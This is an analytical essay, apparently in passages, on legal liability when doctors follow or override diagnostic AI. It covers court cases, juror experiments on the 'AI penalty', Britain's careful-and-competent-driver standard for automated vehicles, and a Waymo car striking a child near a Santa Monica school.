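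A narrower law could keep the duty to use the software but excuse a doctor who overruled it, unless she was grossly negligent. She would still be liable for failing to overrule it when she should have. This would remove most of the pressure to defer to the software, but Froomkin and colleagues worry that it would remove too much, since doctors could then overrule correct diagnoses with little risk of liability.

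One proposal defines reasonable care as the software plus meaningful review by a doctor. A hospital that used the software without that review would fall short, however accurate the software was. A doctor who overruled the software would not automatically be negligent, but she would have to defend her decision on the facts, like any other medical judgment. Supporters of the proposal accept that "meaningful" is vague and expect courts to define it case by case.

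They also admit that their solution is expensive. The patient pays for both a doctor and the software, and some people who could have afforded the software alone may go without care. For those patients, the alternative to software is no diagnosis at all. Strictly requiring human review would hurt them most in places with few doctors.

The proposal specifies who must be involved but gives little guidance on when the doctor should override the software. That depends on how often she would be right when they disagree.

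### Which overrides help patients

Suppose a diagnosis has only two possible answers, such as cancer or no cancer. The AI is right 90 percent of the time and the doctor 80 percent, and their errors are independent, meaning a case the AI gets wrong is no harder for the doctor than any other. In 1,000 cases, both are right in 720 and both are wrong in 20. They disagree in the other 260, and the AI is right in 180 of these and the doctor in 80.

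A doctor who always defers therefore gets 900 diagnoses right, and one who always trusts herself gets 800. But suppose that in 60 of the disagreements the doctor has evidence the AI lacks, and she is right in 45 of them. If she overrides the AI only in those 60 cases, she gains 45 correct diagnoses and loses 15, for a total of 930. The table also includes a doctor who overrides the AI whenever she feels sure, which happens 160 times, and who is right in 65 of those cases.

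| When the doctor overrides the AI | Overrides | Doctor right | Correct diagnoses in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever they disagree | 260 | 80 | 800 |
| Whenever she feels sure | 160 | 65 | 870 |
| Never | 0 | – | 900 |
| Only with evidence the AI lacks | 60 | 45 | 930 |

Overriding helps if the doctor is right in more than half of the cases in which she does it. She is right in only 31 percent of all disagreements, so the odds that the AI is right are 180 to 80, or 2.25 to 1. Her extra evidence justifies an override only if it is more than 2.25 times as likely to turn up when she is right as when she is wrong. In the example, it turned up in 45 of the 80 disagreements in which she was right and in 15 of the 180 in which she was wrong, so it was almost seven times as likely.

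Real errors are probably not independent, because some scans are hard for everyone. If both were wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, they would disagree in only 180, and the AI would be right in 140. The doctor would then need evidence 3.5 times as likely to turn up when she was right as when the AI was right. Experiments in Sánchez's review also suggest that a doctor who sees the AI's answer before forming her own opinion tends to repeat its mistakes. She can avoid this by writing down her diagnosis first.

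As the AI improves, fewer overrides help. If it is right 98 percent of the time and the doctor's accuracy stays at 80 percent, they disagree in 212 of 1,000 cases, and she is right in only 16 of those. For an override to make sense, her evidence has to be more than 12 times as likely to turn up when she is right as when the AI is right. Froomkin and colleagues make the same point about training data. A doctor's correction teaches the software something only if the doctor was right, so a very accurate system would get few useful corrections, though it would also have fewer mistakes to correct.

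Some diagnostic mistakes are much worse than others, and a count of correct diagnoses ignores the difference. Suppose a missed cancer costs a patient $100,000 and a needless biopsy $2,000. If the AI reports cancer and the doctor disagrees, she should cancel the biopsy only if she is more than 98 percent sure there is no cancer. If the AI reports no cancer, a 2 percent chance that it is wrong is enough to justify a biopsy. A doctor should therefore need much stronger evidence to dismiss a warning than to order a test the AI did not recommend. Often she can avoid the choice by ordering another scan or asking a colleague.

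### What a court should ask about an override

In an override case, a court should ask what information the doctor had that the AI lacked, and whether a competent doctor would have thought that information strong enough to outweigh the AI's record, given the harm that each kind of mistake could do. It should not decide the case by asking whether AI is usually better than doctors, because in the example AI is better and 45 patients still benefit from being diagnosed by a doctor who disagreed with it.

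A radiologist has a good reason to override software that flags a shadow on a breast scan if she knows that a surgeon operated at that spot last year and that the shadow matches the scar. Having read scans for 30 years and trusting her eyes is not a good reason, because her 80 percent, compared with the AI's 90 percent, already reflects her experience. A general distrust of machines is not a good reason either. A reason to think the AI unreliable for this patient would count, such as a blurred image or a lack of similar patients in its training data.

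Some software lets the radiologist add the date and site of the operation and analyze the scan again. If hers does, she should normally do this before overriding the AI. If the AI still reports cancer, the operation is a much weaker reason to disagree.

This test fits the professional standard. Under *Bolitho*, a body of medical opinion protects a doctor only if its reasoning is logical, and it is not logical to override a more accurate diagnostician for a reason that its accuracy already reflects. Under the same test, a radiologist who knew about the operation and deferred to the flag anyway could be liable for the needless surgery that followed. If courts punished only bad overrides, doctors would defer even when they knew better, and the number of correct diagnoses would fall from 930 back to 900.

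Courts will have to resist hindsight. In the example, the doctor overrides the AI for 60 patients, and only the 15 she misdiagnoses have any reason to sue. A judge hearing one of their cases learns that the AI was right and the doctor wrong, but doesn't see the 45 patients she diagnosed correctly. The doctor can help protect herself by recording her reason for each override before anyone knows the outcome. A hospital can also track how often its doctors' overrides turn out to be right. A record of 45 right out of 60 would be good evidence that a doctor's judgment deserves weight, while 20 out of 60 would be a reason for the hospital to step in.

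### Two programs and two deaths

American courts have not yet had to apply anything like this test. Two appeals involved doctors who followed a computer program, but neither program was AI in the modern sense, and neither court decided whether the doctors were negligent.

Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* reproduces the Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 opinion in the first case. Joshua Sampson's father had died of a congenital heart defect, and in 2015 Sampson, aged 29, went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, to find out whether he had inherited it. The clinic ran a battery of tests under license from HeartWise, a Texas company. Staff sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked each one as normal or abnormal. The report listed his heart ultrasound as within the normal range. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted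 the actual ultrasound images before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him that he was healthy. He collapsed and died less than three weeks later, and the autopsy found an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

His widow sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise, and the trial judge dismissed everything. The Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that decision:

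| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| The two doctors | Claim goes ahead | Not alleged |
| Isaac Health, the clinic | Claim goes ahead | Claim fails |
| HeartWise, the software company | Claim fails | Claim goes ahead |

The negligence claims against the doctors and clinic survived because the doctors and clinic had never asked the trial judge to dismiss them. The fraud claims concerned advertising. The court thought a jury could find that HeartWise's website had helped persuade Sampson to book, but he saw the posters and brochures in the clinic only after arriving for his appointment.

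HeartWise won on negligence because its job was to enter the data correctly and apply sound thresholds, and the widow offered no evidence that it had done either badly. The doctors were responsible for interpreting the scans and referring Sampson to a specialist. The widow's expert, a cardiologist, testified that HeartWise had built the program for people in their fifties, and he blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29. The doctors also had reason to look beyond the program's report, since Sampson had come because of his father's heart defect. Under the test for overrides, that sort of evidence should have led them to order a fuller examination, even if the program reported normal results.

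The second case is *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), from the Superior Court of New Jersey. Dr. Melissa Sotillo, a gynecologist, was treating Michelle Skounakis for excess weight with a program from a company called Dr. G's. When Skounakis stopped losing weight after almost six months, Sotillo followed the program and added the thyroid drug Cytomel to an appetite suppressant she had already been prescribed. Skounakis died of a blocked coronary artery within 15 days. Cytomel carries a prominent warning about its use for weight loss.

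Her husband's medical expert, a cardiologist, said that the combination had killed her and that Sotillo should have examined her more thoroughly and known about the warning. One judge refused to hear him, partly because he was not an expert on software, and another judge then dismissed the case for lack of expert evidence. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that the cardiologist was criticizing the drugs the program recommended and did not need to know how the program worked. It sent the claims against Sotillo, her practice and Dr. G's back for trial. Its opinion is unpublished and does not bind other courts.

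Following the program did not end the claim against any doctor in either case. The outcomes for the software companies differed because HeartWise's program sorted measurements and left the diagnosis to the clinic, while Dr. G's program recommended the drugs that allegedly killed the patient. The ruling on expert evidence would help patients who sue over AI, since a doctor could testify that the AI's advice was dangerous even if nobody could explain how the AI had produced it.

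No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether a doctor should have followed an AI's diagnosis. The nearest recent ruling came in June 2025, when the High Court in London dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of the 45 citations were fictitious. The client had found the citations with AI tools, and the solicitor had not checked them. The judges said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. They were ruling on professional conduct, not negligence, but Hand's formula would also require this check, because looking up a citation takes a few minutes and relying on a false one can mislead a court.

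### When pilots have to obey

Airline pilots do have a duty to defer to one machine, the collision-warning system. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two screens, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' collision-warning systems instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The controller repeated his instruction and the Russian crew followed it, while the cargo crew followed their warning system, so both planes descended. They collided about half a minute later, and all 71 people aboard died.

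The rules at the time were not clear enough about which instruction took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, has since made explicit that pilots must follow the collision warning even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

The strongest reason for this rule is that the two aircraft's warning systems exchange signals so that they direct the crews in opposite directions. The advice to one crew is therefore safe only if the other crew also obeys. The cargo crew followed its system's advice and died because the Russian crew didn't follow theirs. This reason doesn't apply to a radiologist, because overriding a flag on one patient's scan doesn't make the software's advice about the next patient dangerous.

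Pilots also have only seconds to act, and they rarely know anything relevant that the system does not. The system gets the other plane's height directly from that plane's equipment, while the pilots may be looking for lights in the dark. A rule that allowed overrides would therefore mostly produce bad ones. Obeying a false alarm also does little harm, since the plane climbs or descends a few hundred feet and then returns to its course, whereas a patient who obeys a false alarm may lose a breast.

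Even in aviation, the duty to follow a machine's advice covers only one kind of warning. American regulations make the pilot in command the final authority on operating the aircraft, including when the autopilot is flying. But a court may treat switching off the autopilot in a crisis as evidence of negligence, according to a commentary that Froomkin and colleagues cite.

A few medical decisions resemble the one at Überlingen. An automated defibrillator reads the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and indicates whether to give a shock. The user may be a bystander who cannot read a heart rhythm, and the patient's chance of survival falls with every minute, so a rule that the user should follow the device is sensible. A radiologist, however, usually has time to compare a scan with last year's, read the patient's notes or telephone the surgeon, and a rule that made her obey the software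 would discourage these checks.

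## How jurors and doctors judge people who reject AI advice

Froomkin and colleagues' prediction that doctors will defer to AI for fear of lawsuits depends on whether jurors would blame a doctor for overruling the software. Researchers cannot yet test this with verdicts, because most malpractice claims settle out of court and the rest take years to reach trial. Instead, they have asked volunteers to judge doctors in invented cases as if they were jurors. In two experiments, a doctor accepts or rejects an AI's advice about a cancer drug, and in two others, a radiologist misses something on a scan.

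### Advice on a cancer drug

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an approved AI system, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

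Legal scholars argued in 2019 that the law favors standard care, so a doctor who follows nonstandard AI advice takes an extra risk. Tobia and colleagues tested that view against three others. Under their "follow standard care" model, jurors excuse a doctor who gave the standard dose, whatever the AI recommended, which is roughly what the professional standard implies. Under "follow AI", they excuse a doctor who did what the AI recommended, whatever the dose. Under "follow both", each factor helps, so a doctor is safest giving standard care that the AI recommended and at most risk giving nonstandard care against its advice. Under the "discretionary" model, jurors leave the choice to the doctor and judge all four combinations of dose and advice alike.

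Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with US adults, German adults and German physicians in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They included physicians because German judges appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The results were published in September 2026, but the lay participants answered in 2023 and the physicians in 2023 and 2024.

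The table gives the average ratings. If a doctor rejected the AI's advice and gave the standard dose, the AI had recommended the nonstandard one. The last two rows show the average increase in a doctor's rating for following the AI and for giving the standard dose.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
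| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Gain from following the AI | | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gain from the standard dose | | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

All four groups rated accepting standard AI advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. When the advice was nonstandard, their ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent. The two teams concluded that people consider both standard care and AI advice when judging what is reasonable, and that malpractice law may discourage AI use less than the legal scholars had feared.

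"Equivalent" describes the 2020 result only loosely. Participants rated accepting nonstandard advice about half a point higher than rejecting it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The ratings counted as equivalent because Tobia and colleagues had decided in advance to disregard any gap smaller than half a standard deviation, or about 0.9 points. The word fits the 2023 result for US adults much better, since the gap had shrunk to 0.1 points.

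Tobia and colleagues checked whether their average ratings came from two kinds of juror, those who care only about the AI's advice and those who care only about standard care. If so, the ratings would have clustered at two levels whenever the AI recommended nonstandard care, but they did not. About three-quarters of participants rated both factors as at least moderately important.

A weakness of the 2020 experiment is that about a third of the people who finished it failed comprehension questions about the story. Tobia and colleagues excluded them, which left 761 people judging a doctor who accepted the advice but only 595 judging one who rejected it. They report that the results hold when everyone is included. Tacconelli and colleagues analyzed only 1,202 of their 2,291 US adults.

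Tobia and colleagues expected jurors to give AI advice more weight as it became more common, since people tend to see common behavior as reasonable. But among US adults, the gain from following the AI fell from 1.2 points in 2020 to 0.4 in 2023. The two teams recruited through different survey companies, so the drop may reflect differences between the samples more than a change in public opinion. Neither figure measures how jurors would view the much more capable systems of 2026.

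The German physicians are the hardest group to fit to a model. Tacconelli and colleagues place them under "follow both", but the physicians' ratings rose only slightly when the dose was standard, which could easily be due to chance. The rise when the dose followed the AI's advice probably was not. They rated the nonstandard dose as highly as the standard one if the AI had recommended it. With only 248 physicians in the analysis, "follow AI" describes them at least as well as "follow both". They also came from four university hospitals and were not necessarily the kind of specialists German courts appoint.

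Physicians were more lenient than lay people overall, rating the doctor about 0.7 points higher than US adults did. *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), a US survey, found a similar difference, with 66 percent of the public and 57 percent of physicians saying they would hold the physician responsible when care involving AI goes wrong.

### Missing what the AI found

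Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on radiologists, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave 652 US adults a story about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 others a story about one who missed a cancer. The patient or family sued, and participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Bernstein and colleagues randomly varied what participants learned about an AI that had also read the scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

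| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed the bleed was 17 percentage points more likely to lose the case if an AI had found it than if there had been no AI. In the cancer story, the difference was 14 points. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein calls this the "AI penalty" and suspects that it arises because people think AI is "magic" and never wrong. When the AI had made the same mistake, participants gave the radiologist little or no credit for that.

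Telling participants about the AI's errors helped the radiologist in every version. It helped much more in the brain-bleed story, where it eliminated the penalty, than in the cancer story. Bernstein and colleagues see this as a way to correct inflated ideas about AI, and a defense lawyer would be wise to tell the jury how often the software is wrong. But the two error rates are easy to misread.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 scans show a bleed. A program that never flags anything would be useless, yet only 1 percent of the scans it cleared would be abnormal, the same error rate that led many participants to excuse the radiologist. That rate depends heavily on how rare bleeds are, and a juror cannot use it to judge whether this bleed was hard to see. A more useful figure would be the share of similar bleeds that the software and competent radiologists find.

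The 50 percent figure can mislead in the other direction. If half of the flagged scans are normal, the other half show a bleed, so a radiologist would need strong evidence to dismiss a flag. Participants seem to have concluded from the figure that the AI was often wrong and that the radiologist could reasonably ignore it.

Radiologists who use this kind of software trust it much less than the participants did. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, half trusted the AI when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. A radiologist accused of dismissing a flag could therefore easily find a colleague who would have done the same, and whose testimony would be important under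 the professional standard.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether a radiologist could avoid the penalty by working differently. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the 282-participant experiment, which the team published in March 2026. In the scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. An AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient then receives a blood thinner, which worsens the bleed and causes irreversible brain damage.

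Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. The others read that he had looked at it first without the AI, and again after seeing the flag. In the first group, 106 of 142 people (75 percent) found that he had not met his duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) in the second. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the 53 percent is close to the 56 percent who had sided with the patient when no AI was involved.

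The radiologist's conclusion and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, so the participants who heard about two readings must have been more forgiving because of how he worked. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of looking twice from that of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. That would have required a third group, in which he looked twice after seeing the flag. Bernstein and colleagues also did not test whether a second reading helps a radiologist when the AI has missed the bleed too.

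AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports one explanation, that jurors reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. The claim about deference is hard to accept because the radiologist who read the scan only once had disagreed with the machine. Participants more likely thought he had dismissed its warning too quickly.

Forming an opinion first helps a radiologist avoid copying the AI's mistakes, but a second look by the same person adds no information that the AI lacks. A radiologist who reads every scan twice but dismisses the AI's flags as often as before would face less legal risk without making patients safer.

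The extra reading also takes time. Bernstein, in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), says each practice has to weigh that time against the lower risk of losing a lawsuit. A hospital could limit the added time by requiring the extra reading only for the kinds of scan that lead to the most lawsuits.

### When the penalty harms patients

Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on two things, the chance that the patient comes to harm and the chance that a jury then blames the doctor:

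legal risk = P(harm) × P(liability, given harm)

The experiments measure only the second of these. In *Irène Buvat and Ken Herrmann Talk with Alexander Stremitzer, Kevin Tobia*, Stremitzer says that a doctor with a strong reason to think the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because a patient who is not harmed has no grounds to sue.

That works only when the doctor's reason is strong enough. Suppose jurors blame 50 percent of doctors who agreed with the AI and 73 percent of doctors who overruled it, as in the brain-bleed story. Following the AI's advice has a 10 percent chance of harming this patient, and overruling it has an 8 percent chance.

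| Doctor's choice | Chance of harm | Chance of liability if harm occurs | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Overrule the AI | 8% | 73% | 5.8% |

Overruling the AI lowers a doctor's legal risk only if it reduces the patient's chance of harm below about 6.8 percent. If overruling would leave that chance between 6.8 and 10 percent, a doctor who thinks only about lawsuits will follow the AI's advice even though she believes it is worse for her patient.

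Baird told Penn State that this leads to anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests for patients. The German physicians' answers suggest that court experts could create a similar but weaker incentive, since the physicians rated even the least popular decision 5.31 out of 7.

### What jurors make of a flag

A juror who hears that software flagged a bleed on the scan could use that fact in several ways. She could compare the radiologist with the software and blame him for doing worse. She could take the flag as evidence that the bleed was visible, and infer that a competent radiologist would have seen it. Or she could treat the flag as a warning and ask whether the radiologist responded to it sensibly. The first approach in effect adopts Abbott's proposal, while the other two still compare the radiologist with a competent radiologist.

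Evidence that a bleed was visible is valuable because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once it is known. *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes an experiment about whether a city should have employed staff to tend a bridge. People who knew an accident had happened gave significantly higher estimates of the danger than people asked to judge it in advance.

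Scans are especially prone to this problem. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin as writing that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, "it is not easy to convince them" to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. *Beyond Individual Fault* proposes a way of assessing liability in obstetrics that separates what was present from what a doctor could reasonably have detected at the time.

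Every participant in the radiology experiments knew that the bleed or cancer was there, and more than half blamed the radiologist even when no AI was involved. No group judged the reading without knowing the outcome, so the experiments cannot show how much of that blame came from hindsight.

The AI's reading is free of hindsight bias because the software read the scan before anyone knew what would happen, whereas an expert witness who says the bleed was obvious already knows where to look. But software can detect things that people can't, so a flag proves only that the software could pick up the bleed. A miss by good software is also evidence that the bleed was hard to see. Participants counted such a miss substantially in the radiologist's favor only after learning that few of the scans the AI cleared were abnormal.

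The results make most sense if many participants saw the AI's flag as a warning and judged the radiologist by what he did about it, rather than by whether he performed as well as the AI. If they had compared him with the AI, a radiologist who missed the same bleed as the AI should have won far more often than one who worked without AI. The double-reading experiment is stronger evidence. The AI found the bleed in both versions, and the bleed was equally visible in each, so the radiologist fell equally short of the AI. Yet 22 percentage points fewer participants blamed him when he had looked twice.

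The cancer-drug experiments suggest the same thing. US adults in 2023 hardly marked down a doctor who rejected an AI's nonstandard advice and gave the usual dose, as they would have if they had measured the doctor by the AI. They seem to have treated the AI's support more like a colleague's second opinion, which makes a decision look more reasonable without making it compulsory.

A further experiment could separate these explanations. Suppose the radiologist had no AI, and the patient's expert ran the software on the scan after the lawsuit began. The radiologist would have had no warning to ignore. If participants still blamed him more than when they heard nothing about software, they would be using the software's result either as a standard for his performance or as evidence that the bleed was visible. Telling some participants that most radiologists miss such bleeds would show which. None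 of the four experiments tried this, although a patient suing over a failure to use AI would probably rely on an expert's test of this kind.

### From a vignette to a trial

Participants in all four experiments read a short story, or vignette, heard no witnesses and answered alone. Before the double-reading story, Bernstein and colleagues told them that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use, but did not tell them what radiologists ordinarily do with an AI flag. In a real trial, experts for each side would argue about that practice. In the brain-bleed story, one sentence about false alarms reduced the share siding with the patient from 73 percent to 49 percent, so a day of expert testimony could matter much more than the AI's result.

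Some of these cases would never reach a jury. A doctor who rejected nonstandard advice and gave the standard dose could ask the judge to dismiss the claim. If nobody disputed that the dose was standard, the judge might well agree, even though US adults in 2020 gave that doctor the second-lowest rating. In England, judges decide almost all negligence cases without juries and rely on medical experts, so the physicians' answers are the closest evidence for English law.

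Jurors also decide together, which could widen or narrow the differences between groups. In a simple model, juries of 12 are drawn at random from people like those in the double-reading experiment, and the side with more votes at the start always wins. If 75 percent of people would blame the radiologist, a majority would be against him in about 94 juries out of 100. If 53 percent would, a majority would be against him in about 47, and another 22 would be evenly split. The gap would grow from 22 points among individuals to 47 points among juries. Discussion could also narrow it, for instance if a juror reminded the others that everyone now knows where the bleed was.

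The radiology experiments also gave participants only one person to blame. A real patient might sue the hospital that set the workflow and the company that made the software, and a jury could divide the fault between them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gave 199 US participants stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or lost data, and let them divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. A third put some of the blame on the AI. When these participants learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, they often moved that blame to the user or the victim. A yes-or-no question about a radiologist cannot show whether some people who answered "no" blamed the AI.

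## Judging the machine against a careful human

When a driverless car hits someone, there is no driver whose conduct a court can judge, so the court has to decide how well the car should have driven. One answer is to expect it to drive as well as a careful human driver, which would make the company behind the car liable if one would have avoided the collision.

Most jurors drive, so they can apply this test without learning how the software works. If a driverless car runs a red light, they know that a careful driver would have stopped. A victim who claims a design defect may have to hire engineers to analyze the system and propose a better one, which can cost more than the damages for a broken wrist. Courts can also use the test for the first machine of its kind. If one company runs the only driverless taxis in a country, a court can still compare them with human drivers.

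Judging the machine against a careful human also preserves the protection victims had when people drove. Suppose a taxi company's human drivers would carelessly injure 100 people a year, and the driverless cars that replace them injure 20 in crashes that a careful driver would have avoided. If a court asks what a careful driver would have done in each crash, all 20 can recover, and the company still pays for 80 fewer injuries than before. If the court asked only whether the fleet was safer than people overall, those 20 would get nothing, although each could have sued a human driver.

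### Britain's careful and competent driver

A regulator has to judge a driverless car before any accident has happened. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle may drive without a person monitoring it only if the transport secretary decides, with the help of a published statement of safety principles, that it can do so safely and legally. The principles must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The wording resembles Britain's definition of careless driving, which is driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver.

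The government published draft principles in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation document that also gives the history of the standard. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, had earlier considered three possibilities:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
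- safer overall than the average human driver

The average human driver is the easiest standard for a driverless car to beat, because drunk and distracted drivers raise the average injury rate. Suppose that human drivers injure 100 people in 100 million miles, and that drunk and distracted drivers cause 60 of those injuries in only 20 million miles. The average is then one injury every million miles, but the other drivers injure someone only every 2 million. A driverless car that injured someone every 1.5 million miles would beat the average and still be more dangerous than a careful driver.

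Matching a driver who never causes an accident is much harder than matching real careful drivers, who sometimes have lapses. Negligence law is closer to requiring the accident-free driver than it seems, because courts treat each lapse as negligent. A regulator who compares a fleet with careful drivers as a group allows the fleet as many lapses as those drivers have. A "careful driver" standard can therefore be more demanding in court than in a licensing decision.

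Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions' consultation agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer, and the Commissions left the choice to ministers. An earlier government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, which 56 percent of respondents supported and 39 percent opposed. The government asked again in 2025, and a number of respondents said the standard was too low for machines that could do better.

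The Department for Transport kept the careful-driver standard anyway, for three main reasons. Nobody had defined a higher standard, and many of the behaviors respondents suggested for one, such as noticing hazards, also described a careful driver. A higher British standard would add to the requirements manufacturers expect to meet internationally. It would also delay driverless cars and any reduction in accidents they might bring.

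The lack of a definition is the weakest of these reasons. Respondents suggested earlier detection of hazards as a criterion, and engineers can measure how soon a car detects a pedestrian. The argument about delay is stronger, but a higher standard might also make people more willing to accept the cars. The department cites research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

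The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and trial fleets will be too small to produce a meaningful figure for years. Abbott puts the American rate at about one death per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive some 300 million miles without killing anyone before statisticians could be 95 percent confident that it was safer than that, and Waymo's entire fleet had driven 271 million by June 2026. A target for injuries would be quicker to test because they are far more common than deaths, but a car still needs approval before it can drive enough miles to show that it meets one.

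The draft therefore describes behavior. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, predicting hazards, adapting to the weather, and taking particular care around children and other vulnerable people. Driverless cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. Comparisons with human drivers should use data on British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact definition of a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner, a standard few motorists could meet.

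Testing behavior is less reliable when the driver is a machine. An examiner who watches a learner handle ten junctions can reasonably assume that the learner will not mistake a white truck for the sky, but software may drive perfectly for an hour and then make a mistake no person would make. The Department for Transport accepts that driverless cars may bring new kinds of risk, and the Act requires the government to report on their performance every year.

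A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same standard, calling for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". It would also require the manufacturer to have a system for managing safety, evidence that its testing methods are sound, and a structured argument that the car is free from unreasonable risk. In June 2026 the department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it. Both standards are minimums, and the British Act would let ministers choose a higher one.

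Neither decides who pays after a crash. In Britain, an earlier act, from 2018, makes the insurer pay when a self-driving vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, even if no one was careless. American courts have no such general rule, so the choice of comparator can determine whether a victim recovers anything.

### A child outside a school

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was empty. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed the road quickly, through the gap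 between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was going 17 miles an hour and braked, but its front right corner hit her and she fell. She walked to the curb with minor injuries.

Waymo argued that the crash showed how safe its system is. According to Insurance Journal, the company said that the car slowed from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that its peer-reviewed model showed a fully attentive human driver hitting the girl at about 14. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed:

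(14 ÷ 6)² ≈ 5.4

The modeled human would have hit her with more than five times the energy. If both drivers braked equally hard, the whole difference comes from the human reacting about three-tenths of a second later.

Waymo's comparison puts the human driver in the same situation as the car, which presumably means already doing 17 miles an hour when the girl appeared. It is a good test of who reacts faster, but careful drivers also slow down beforehand when they can see that a child might run out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its own investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A driver who saw all that had good reason to slow down.

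A rough calculation shows how much a lower speed would have helped. It assumes that the car and the person brake equally hard, hard enough to stop from 40 miles an hour in 80 feet, and that the person takes one second to react. The two impact speeds Waymo gave then imply that the girl came into view about 30 feet ahead and that the car took about 0.7 seconds to start braking.

| Speed when the girl appears | Attentive person | Waymo's car |
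|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at about 9 mph | Stops |
| 13 mph | Stops | Stops |

An attentive person driving at 13 miles an hour would have stopped in time, while Waymo's car reacted faster but hit her because it was going 17. The estimate is crude, but the pattern of hits and stops is the same for any human reaction time between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds, with the distance adjusted to match.

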